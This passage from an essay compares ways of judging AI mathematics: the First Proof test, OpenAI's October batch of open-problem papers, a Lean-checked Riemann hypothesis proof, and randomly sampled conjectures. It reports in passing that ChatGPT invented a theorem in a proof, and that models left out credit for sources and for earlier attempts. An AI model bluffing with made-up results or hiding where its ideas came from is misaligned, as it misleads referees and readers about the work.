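The new scoring also distinguished honest failures from bluffs. A system that admitted it had only a partial result got zero for correctness instead of a negative score. In June, the editors rejected both ProofCouncil's candid partial result on Problem 4 and ChatGPT's invented theorem. Under October's rules, the first would have scored zero and the second presumably less, which seems fairer to the referees who have to read the bad proofs.

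### The June verdict after the autumn results

Nature reported that AI had fallen short of top mathematicians in the June test, but four months later, on 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, all produced by an internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs, and 14 others needed repairs.

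One result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, says that all the nontrivial zeros lie on the line where the real part is 1/2. Mathematicians had never excluded zeros from any vertical strip beside that line, but OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis, found with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day.

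The June verdict is still a fair description of the four systems the organisers tested, but it was out of date within months as a statement about the limits of AI.

The October zeta result also affects the argument about adapting known proofs, since an AI system that mostly recombines published ideas can evidently still prove something no one else could. The paper on the result describes the model's contribution as making two existing methods compatible, yet number theorists had not expected anyone to get so far without proving the Riemann hypothesis itself.

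The complaints about credit have held up better. *On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations* objects that OpenAI posted a result over the summer without citing a relevant earlier paper, which was the first hit in a simple web search. It suggests that OpenAI may have been careless, or that its model may have absorbed the literature so thoroughly that it can't identify where an idea came from. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which accompanied the October release, OpenAI committed to improving the citations and exposition in future papers. Lean only checks whether a proof is correct, so the complete Lean proofs that OpenAI provided for 42% of the problems don't address either issue.

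### Selected successes and fixed lists

OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems to get its 372 results. If it fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 234 problems, its success rate was just under 6%. Suppose someone had picked ten of the 4,000 at random and scored the model on those, as First Proof does with its ten lemmas. The chance of a score of zero would have been

$$(1 - 0.0585)^{10} \approx 0.55,$$

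and the chance of zero or one about 89%. The model that produced the most remarkable collection of results in the field would probably have looked hopeless. GPT-6 Astra, a public model, solved seven of ten in First Proof's test the same month, but those were problems that people had already solved in at most 12 pages.

The Riemann hypothesis is a single problem, so it has no success rate. Alpöge also guided the approach part of the way, which First Proof would not allow. The proof shows how far a mathematician and an AI system can get on one of the hardest problems known. It doesn't help someone estimate the chance that a model will prove the next lemma they need, and a First Proof score could not have predicted the proof.

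*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) adds a third kind of evidence by testing OpenAI's models on conjectures that nobody had picked for their importance or difficulty. It took one open conjecture from each of 200 randomly sampled recent mathematics papers. A model tried to prove or refute each conjecture, and stronger models then tried the unresolved ones, using the earlier attempts as notes.

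| Pass | Model | Conjectures attempted | Proofs proposed | Counterexamples proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 33 | 49 |
| 2 | GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 11 | 15 |
| 3 | GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 11 | 6 |

The models proposed an answer to 125 of the 200 conjectures, or 63%. The median costs of the three passes add up to about \$3 per conjecture. Fresh copies of the same models reviewed the answers and accepted 84%. No specialists checked the answers, and Jenne and colleagues warn against reading these figures as a rate of newly solved problems.

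Many of the answers were also less interesting than one would expect from the total. The reviewing models classed about 60% of the accepted counterexamples from the first two passes as "off-the-shelf", meaning that a specialist would routinely have tried them. Some refuted only a conjecture's careless wording. One in number theory was the trivial group, which has a single element, and another in graph theory was a graph with a single vertex. Whoever posed those conjectures probably meant to exclude such cases. Nine of the proofs were of conjectures that a later paper had already settled, although three of the nine used an independent argument.

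First Proof mostly avoids these issues because a mathematician has already solved each test question. In June another expert also checked the contributor's solution before the test, so a system was unlikely to pass by exploiting a missing assumption. The contributors' earlier work makes the test less like research but also makes a pass easier to interpret.

How people choose the problems also affects the kind of answer AI finds. Counterexamples made up 56% of the answers to the sampled conjectures but only 21% of OpenAI's October results, probably because mathematicians have already tried the obvious counterexamples to famous problems, while a conjecture near the end of a recent paper may have had no serious attempts. So neither 6% nor 63% is a general success rate for AI on open problems.

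The random sample also offers some evidence about the citation errors. Jenne and colleagues asked for precise citations in the first pass because of what First Proof's June referees had found, and the answers cited an average of 3.3 outside sources. But the model seemed to focus on reviewing the literature instead of working on the conjecture, with a median of 18 web searches per problem. The team turned off web search for the later passes. In seven of the 11 proofs from the third pass, the model built on the earlier attempts without acknowledging them.

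Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a newer benchmark, a fixed list of 68 significant problems of Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. The mathematician Thomas Bloom selected the problems, and AI systems have to prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget. Because the problems are written in Lean, a computer can check the answers, so scoring doesn't require finding thirty referees. But the score doesn't reflect whether a proof is readable or credits the people whose ideas it uses.
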